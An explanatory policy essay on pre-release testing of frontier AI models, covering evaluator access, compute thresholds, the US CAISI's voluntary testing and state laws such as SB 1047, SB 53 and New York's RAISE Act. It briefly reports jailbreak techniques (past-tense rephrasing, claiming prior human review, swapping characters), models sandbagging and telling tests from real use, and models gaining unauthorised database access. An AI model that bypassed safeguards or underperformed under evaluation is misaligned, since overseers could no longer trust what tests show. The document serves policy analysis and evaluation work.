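# Pre-deployment evaluation requirements for AI: research or regulation?

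## What outside evaluation before release means, and when it becomes a restriction

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer makes it available outside the company. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Some also let government bodies and private organisations test their models, usually under voluntary agreements, and several laws and bills would require the developers of the most capable models to accept outside scrutiny. Supporters mostly present these measures as a way to gather evidence about a poorly understood technology. Opponents regard them as a form of licensing and expect them to slow innovation. Either side can be right about a particular bill, because "evaluation" can mean anything from advice the developer is free to ignore to a decision that blocks release.

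### Frontier models and how people test them

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Under this definition, an unchanged model can drop out of the class as the best models improve.

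Evaluators usually begin by testing what such a model can do, for example whether it can find an unknown software flaw and write the code to exploit it, or walk a novice through making a pathogen. They prefer to test a version of the model that does not refuse, since refusals hide what it is able to do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, often receives models with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

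The safeguards need a separate test. In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to get the model to do what its developer trained it not to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

Outside reviewers can also evaluate the company itself. They can read its risk assessments, interview its staff and check whether it does what it says it does. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for this last task, confirming that a specific claim is true. They use "audit" for a systematic review that gives outsiders assurance about a company's claims or its compliance with a standard. Outsiders have evaluated companies much less than they have tested models. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment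 of any frontier company's safety culture.

Finding a dangerous capability in a test is stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a tester gets a model to break into a network, the model can do it, but if the tester fails, a better prompt or another week might have worked. Models can also underperform when they are being tested, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists how well tests before release predict risk afterwards among the field's open questions. Any rule that attaches legal consequences to a clean result would have to account for this uncertainty.

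### Who does the testing, and what they need

Few organisations can do outside evaluations. Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and CAISI has much less. The private testers are mostly small non-profits with a speciality, such as METR, Apollo Research (deception by models) and SecureBio (biological risks). Brundage and colleagues guessed that the whole field employed a few hundred people full time. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment.

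Whoever tests needs access, and only the developer can give it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model into three depths:

- With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of its inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each word, and can train it further on data of their choosing.
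- With white-box access, they can inspect and alter everything, which gives the most accurate results and the most opportunity for theft.

Testers also want enough time and information about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can usually find only the obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. But if testing takes longer, the developer has to supervise the testers for longer, the release may be delayed, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version tested is not the one customers will get.

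Giving a model to testers does not normally count as releasing it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The definition also excludes a company's use of its own model in-house. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so a company may use such a system for months before a rule that applies only at release covers it. SB 53 deals with internal use separately, through risk assessments that developers must summarise for the state.

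### Why lawmakers count computing power

A company needs to know whether a statute applies to it, preferably before it spends the money to train a model. It can't determine that from a definition like "no more than a year behind the best," so lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, the same figure used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

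Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 of those chips running at full speed for six months, so a training run that large is deliberate and expensive.

Training a model with more compute costs more, so a high compute threshold spares small firms. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, so a developer who cuts compute to avoid the law will generally end up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler nonetheless call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for danger. They would use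 it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then base the developer's obligations on the results of that closer look.

Two difficulties with training thresholds have grown since Heim and Koessler wrote. The first is deciding what to count. They would have left out the further training that follows a model's main training run, because it usually came to about 1 per cent of the total computing power used in training. California counts it, and that now seems the better choice, because Brundage and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, a form of later training by trial and reward, has become more important. The second is that, as they also report, the computing power a model uses while answering has become more important, and no training threshold can count it.

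The other difficulty is that a fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. It also considers covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would catch a steady 14 to 16 models in the median forecast. Developers would then find it harder to predict whether they were covered, because that would depend on what their rivals had trained. California has kept the fixed threshold but told its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change it.

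### Four questions to ask of any rule

Proposals differ less in the tests they describe than in what surrounds the tests. Four questions bring this out.

1. Must the developer take part?
2. Must release wait?
3. Can a bad result stop release?
4. What are the findings for?

An evaluation rule can require a developer to take part in testing, to wait before release, or to pass. These are separate burdens, but people arguing about AI bills often treat them as one. A developer may have to hand over a model and still be free to release it that afternoon, or may have to wait 30 days and then be free to release it whatever the testers found. It has to pass only if someone can block the release because of a bad result.

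A bill with no waiting period can still impose a wait if it requires testing to finish before release, because a tester's backlog can then delay the release. If there is a pass mark, somebody has to set it. In the commentary *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a self-described sceptic of new regulation, considers a proposal to make labs evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, and asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. The question is fair, since Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. The findings may go to the developer so that it can fix the model, to officials who want to know what is coming, to a legislature deciding whether to pass a law, or to an authority deciding whether to block the release.

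### One bad result under three rules

Suppose a developer, Larch, plans to release a new model in three weeks. Outside testers have it try to break into ten simulated computer networks like those a water utility runs. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into seven without help, while Larch's previous model broke into one. With the safeguards on, the testers still get it to attack two.

Under a voluntary agreement, the testers send Larch their findings and Larch decides what to do. It may strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or sell only to customers it has vetted. It may also release the model unchanged on the planned day and decline to submit its next model for testing. Contracts often limit what the testers can publish, and testers who hope to evaluate Larch's future models have a reason to be tactful. Any restraint on Larch comes from outside the agreement, through its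 published safety policy, its customers or the prospect of a lawsuit.

Now suppose the law requires Larch to take part in the test but sets no pass mark. Larch cannot keep the result from the government, but it has the same choices about release as before, including releasing on the planned date. If the law also sets a waiting period, Larch has those choices a little later. No official can use the finding about the seven networks to forbid the release. Still, the finding probably matters more than it did under the agreement, because a company that goes ahead despite a written official warning will have a harder time persuading a court that it took reasonable care.

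Under a licence, Larch may not release the model until an authority approves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such a "release gate", where regulators dissatisfied with the results could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. Larch can do that work and reapply, seek approval for a narrower release, appeal if the law allows it, or shelve the model. Licences can differ in what they cover. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which takes US approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants as its models, considers licences for training a model, for publishing its weights (the numbers that make it up) and for giving customers access. Only some of these would let Larch keep using an unapproved model in-house.

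The testers learned the same thing about the model in all three cases.

### Research and restriction together

A test can be both research and a restriction, because "research" describes the test's purpose and "restriction" describes what the developer is no longer free to do. The voluntary test, the compulsory study and the licence therefore don't each have to be classed as one or the other. The compulsory study restricts Larch even if nobody can ever refuse Larch permission to release, since its engineers must spend time on the study and it must share its secrets with outsiders. A licensing test that finds seven broken networks also produces knowledge, whatever the authority then does with it.

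Some advocates of regulation want it to serve research as well. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, which makes a shortage of evidence a reason to impose such rules rather than delay them. SB 53, a binding law with penalties, follows this reasoning. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, Ziosi (2026) describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy.

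Opponents may argue that evaluation without the power to block a release is only the first step towards licensing. For some proposals, that is true. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a sequence in which companies share their own test results, independent bodies take over the testing, and "in time" regulators decide whether to authorise release. But a legislature would have to grant the power to refuse release, however many findings the evaluators had gathered, and opponents can fight that step when it is proposed.

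The choice of rule also affects how well the research shows what a model can do. Under voluntary agreements, developers have a large say in the timing, scope and publication of tests, so the published results may be biased in their favor. If models have to reach a pass mark, developers have a motive to prepare them for the test.

The concern about innovation is that required testing takes time, costs money and can lead officials to block useful models by mistake. AI developers compete on speed, so one that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Small firms may find even a light audit too burdensome and drop a product, a possibility that Brundage and colleagues concede while arguing for audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so it prefers to start by requiring transparency.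 Brookings credits California with trying to build an evidence base "without freezing a technology". Licensing worries this camp most, because few people will ever see the harm done when an official wrongly blocks a useful model. Drugs and medical devices offer some evidence of how much delay testing causes.

The safety concern is about who decides whether to release a model, and when. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and gains the most from releasing it, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testing by the UK institute and CAISI has already found problems that developers then fixed before release. The dangers have also become less hypothetical. Ziosi points to models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. People who hold this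 view doubt that voluntary testing will reach the developers who most need it, and many doubt that a finding is worth much if nobody can act on it. Some releases also cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot retrieve the copies if a later test finds a problem.

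## Testing by agreement at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government has had agreements to test unreleased models since 2024. The agreements do not require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. CAISI does the testing, with a small budget and no enforcement power. This testing is the clearest existing case of evaluation as research.

### From safety institute to standards center

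CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST, the federal standards agency, after its 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive their major new models before and after public release, work with them on methods for evaluating and reducing risks, and collaborate with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding.

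Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Testing continued, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

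CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its testing. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its published work since mid-2025 carries the name CAISI. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the head of NIST was also its acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

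### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often a version with weakened safeguards or none. The testers look mainly for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which matters most for weapons risks because a tester without clearance may not be able to tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

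CAISI shares what it learns with the developer, which decides what to change. In earlier work with Anthropic, the testers got past the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld. NIST calls such fixes "voluntary product improvements".

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST has not said how many of these took place before release, or how many led a developer to change something. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release and how. That seems like the right test, but outsiders can't yet apply it to most of the evaluations.

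NIST did not promise public reports when it announced the May agreements. The detailed evaluations CAISI has published recently are of Chinese models, which it tested after their release. They still show how CAISI measures a model.

### Two published evaluations

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports results on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. It chose the benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them to suit the results. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it less likely that any developer had trained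 a model on the answers.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer hard science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
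| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. If p is the probability that the model solves the task, then log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ. The ratio of two models' odds of success depends only on the gap in their abilities, so it is the same for every task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

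CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two months. The difference is a good argument for outside testing, because DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report and looked better on them. But the eight-month estimate is an average, and it depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five domains equally. DeepSeek V4 was close to the best models in mathematics and far behind them in hacking.

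A second report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), deals more directly with a danger. It describes tests that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 on the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The report came out a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing its weights. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 produced no such attacks.

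In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which an expert would need around 20 hours to break into and take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. CAISI and the UK institute concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. They noted that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models whose weights are not public, to measure the most those models could do. The versions available to the public have these safeguards on.

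### What CAISI means by measurement science

CAISI describes its field as measurement science, the study of how to assess the capabilities and effects of AI systems. The name comes from NIST's older work on physical measurement, where a reading is of little use unless someone can state what it measures and how far off it might be. Keller and colleagues write that many AI evaluations meet neither requirement.

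The basic problem is validity. A benchmark's designers may measure how often a model answers mathematics problems correctly and call the result "mathematical reasoning", but a model can score well without reasoning, for instance if the problems were in its training data. Evaluators have no settled way to find out how much of a test a model has already seen, or to decide whether publishing a benchmark helps other researchers more than it spoils the benchmark for later use. Keller and colleagues also ask how to separate a model's best or worst performance from its average. The difference is important for safety. Kimi K3's average run ended about halfway through the network attack, while its best run finished it.

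Test results are also hard to interpret. Some are published without error bars. Many lack a human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 60 per cent is alarming or lower than any competent professional would get. Evaluators have no agreed methods for combining different tests into one judgement or for using one AI system to grade another. Other questions concern real-world effects, such as whether a model helps people carry out biological laboratory work. CAISI has begun to publish on some of these problems. NIST AI 800-3, one of its papers, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis, according to NIST.

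The tests still have value, and the Kimi K3 report would be useful to anyone defending a small network. But their limits make a pass mark hard to justify at present. An official who had to approve or refuse a model based on these scores would need answers that the official's own testers say they do not have.

### Bills to put the voluntary role into law

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, the trade outlet FedScoop notes, so an administration can rename, redirect or neglect it without anyone's approval. Several bills would give it a statutory basis. The main one is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced with two colleagues in February 2026. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, another trade outlet. The Software & Information Industry Association,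 a trade body, supports the new version and argues that NIST lacks resources, in a statement released by Senator Todd Young's office (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would establish CAISI within NIST to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. CAISI would use public information and whatever companies chose to provide. NIST and the Department of Energy would also run a programme in which companies could volunteer their models for testing, with priority given to tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

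The bill gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority, and its testing provisions do not require anyone to disclose anything. CAISI could not demand a model, delay a release or penalise a developer for ignoring its findings.

Some of the bill's other provisions might also limit the research. A company could decide which of its information was confidential and therefore exempt from freedom of information requests. Only the company and CAISI could see that information. Read literally, this rule would make it harder for experts from other agencies to keep taking part in testing. NIST could publish pooled results that did not identify companies, but it would not have to. The testing programmes would end after seven years, with a review within three years of their start. Success in that review would be measured by collaboration between the partners and wider use of AI, not by whether the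 tests found or reduced any danger.

The House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would also establish a center for AI evaluation in statute. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its current allocation, for voluntary standards and evaluation. A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give CAISI regulatory powers.

### Is a voluntary tester independent?

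The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued for voluntary testing in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system for frontier models. FAI's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) doubts that the president can legally force companies into such a review, but existing law allows a voluntary one. Companies could share with CAISI models that have substantially new capabilities, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could then pay to help state and local governments, businesses and others protect their systems. FAI adds that a voluntary review would spare companies a public backlash and might prevent heavier requirements.

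This is a sensible use of test results, because a water utility can fix its software without anybody having the power to block a model. But the utility needs time, and under a voluntary scheme the developer decides how much it gets. FAI's point about avoiding heavier rules is a reason for companies to like the scheme, and so a weaker reason for anyone else to trust it. Companies also have other motives for taking part. Ronald Lewis, a security executive quoted by SecureWorld, says that participation makes them look responsible and stimulates demand for security products.

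Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI is not independent of the industry it tests. It relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It also focuses largely on national security, leaving out matters like privacy. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits. These institutes would have their own computing power and stable funding free of commercial pressure, and they would publish their methods and results.

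Separate funding would reduce the temptation to please a sponsor, but the institutes would still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model unless a law required access. Hatheway's objection is therefore strongest as an argument for compulsory access, which a law could provide without giving anyone a veto over release.

CAISI's troubles in 2026 came more visibly from the government than from the companies. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared in July, but by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to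 report informally to a White House office (ABC News). Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, but either way, a tester that can't publish is of little use to the public, to other researchers or to a legislature trying to decide whether voluntary testing is enough.

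### The four questions applied to CAISI

Participation is voluntary. Five large developers have signed agreements, which do not apply to companies that decline to sign. Developers can also release a model before CAISI finishes testing it. The 30-day access window in the June 2026 executive order is a separate arrangement.

Only the developer can decide to stop a release because of a bad result. The developer might lose the federal government as a customer, though, because CAISI has also agreed to help evaluate AI systems that the government is considering buying. The developer can use the findings to fix its model, and officials can use them to learn what new models can do and how the United States compares with China.

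## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

CAISI cannot compel developers to do anything, but state legislators began by trying to impose binding rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California settled for a disclosure law in 2025. New York passed a similar release ban and then dropped it. In July 2026 Illinois took up another idea from SB 1047, a yearly outside audit.

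### SB 1047 and the ban on unreasonable risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

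Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm. Before release, it had to assess the model, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it in-house only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The later state laws do not contain this restriction on in-house use.

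If this bill had applied to Larch, the invented developer from earlier, when it found that its new model could break into seven of ten simulated utility networks, Larch would have run the tests itself, because the bill did not require outside testing before release. Larch would then have decided whether the risk was unreasonable with the safeguards on, without needing any official to agree. It would have had until 30 days after the release to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.

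An attorney general who thought Larch had judged wrongly could sue and ask a court to block the model. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest models trained from scratch that the bill covered, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047 would therefore have restricted release without requiring a licence. A developer confident in its model could have released it on the planned day and defended the decision afterwards.

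From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, including with the release ban. A state agency would have written rules for the audits, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted reports. The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and weapons experts.

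### Startups, open models and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose startup had raised $230 million, also opposed the bill and wrote that it would harm US innovation, Fortune (2024) reported.

The objection was weak as a claim about startups' own obligations, because very few startups spend $100 million on computing for one model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered among several points that opponents had misrepresented. Startups had more reason to worry about the models they build on, many of which larger companies provide free by publishing the weights.

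The bill did not forbid publishing weights, and its shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled. But the developer's tests had to account for what others might do to the model afterwards, including removing its safeguards. A company that has published a model's weights cannot watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as a company selling access can, so it would have had more trouble showing that the same model posed no unreasonable risk. This is a real disadvantage for open models, though it is hard to see how a ban on unreasonable risk could avoid it, since nobody can recall published weights.

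Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave different reasons for opposing the bill, mainly that it regulated models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified.

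The point about small models is fair, but it is a reason to cover more models, which would have made the bill more burdensome. The point about settings fits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones. A bank's lending model is risky because of where the bank uses it, whereas a general chatbot that can write working attack code can do so for any customers who get past its safeguards, whatever they signed up to use it for. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that voluntary industry commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

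The veto message did not mention the release ban, the audits, startups or open models.

### SB 53: a safety plan without the ban

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill and likewise takes no account of where a model is used. The objection that size is a poor basis for regulation therefore applies equally to both bills. They differ in how much they require of developers.

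SB 53 kept the written safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the release ban, the audit, the shutdown duty and the Board of Frontier Models. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework, so a company with little revenue can train a very capable model and have to publish only a short report with its contact details, the model's intended uses and similar facts. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation might then be needed.

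A framework must describe, among other topics, how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response and how it uses outside assessors. SB 53 sets no standard that the framework must meet on these points, but the developer must follow what it has written. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to limiting release. If Larch's framework promises never to release a model that can break into utility networks unaided, releasing one breaks the law. The requirement partly addresses Wiener's complaint about unenforceable commitments.

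It is only partial because Larch writes the promise and can rewrite it. Larch would have to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If Larch broke the promise without rewriting it, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue at which this duty applies. SB 53 does not provide for a court order to block the release.

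When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can include this information in its ordinary technical report on the day of release. The law does not require it to involve third-party evaluators, so it can comply by stating that none were involved.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required much more. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, shows that developers would have had to publish the results of risk assessments by outside contractors. They would also have had to disclose how much access the contractors got before release and for how long, whether the contractors were independent, and what limits the developer put on their work or on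 what they could tell the public and officials. Readers need these details to judge an evaluation, because even a respected tester's involvement is much less reassuring if the tester had only a week and could not discuss what it found.

The committee also added a yearly outside audit of whether developers followed their own safety plans, starting in 2030 to give what it called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. By September, the bill no longer included the audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, still opposed it, but other trade groups said they would drop their opposition if the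 legislature amended it.

The weakness of requiring disclosure without setting standards soon became visible. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reports that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors. Bullock still thinks the law's light touch is good overall.

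### New York's ban, passed and then removed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began much closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing to train, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered smaller models trained to imitate one of these at a cost of more than $5 million. Developers had to write a safety protocol and put safeguards in place, and could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, put the penalties at $10 million to $30 million.

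Governor Kathy Hochul responded by proposing a complete rewrite. Legislators at first refused to weaken the bill that much, City & State New York (2025) reported, but their leaders won some changes. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year. In her signing memorandum, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The signed statute therefore still contained a release ban for some months, despite the political agreement to rewrite it.

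Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the law no longer includes the release ban. Developers must instead publish reports like those California requires, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The complaint about specificity had some force, since the original act left developers to work out which risks were unreasonable, but the amendments removed the ban instead of making it more specific.

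Accounts differ on which version of New York's RAISE Act included an audit requirement. Cooley says the original act required a yearly independent audit, which the amendments then dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the requirement in the bill as introduced. By both accounts, the final law does not require an audit.

The amendments still gave New York an oversight office, which California lacks. The office is in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), and the department has some power to make rules. In theory, it could use that power to require fuller disclosures than xAI's. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies with much rigour.

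### Who chooses the safeguards?

Defenders say these laws leave the technical decisions to the companies. Salib, a law professor who describes himself as generally sceptical of AI regulation, made this case for SB 1047 and for the RAISE Act as passed. He argued that both bills required a company to publish a plan and act reasonably, but let it choose from thousands of possible safeguards the ones that would harm innovation least.

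This is mostly right about the text. SB 1047 required one specific safeguard, the ability to shut a model down, but otherwise called for "appropriate" measures and reasonable care. Companies could have chosen their other safeguards, but under both bills a court could have decided afterwards whether those were good enough, and a company that misjudged this could have faced penalties of tens of millions of dollars. Salib praises as flexible the same wording that Hochul criticised as vague.

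SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act fit the defence better, because the company also sets the standard by which the state judges its safeguards. That removes most of the uncertainty for developers, but it also allows a company to promise very little.

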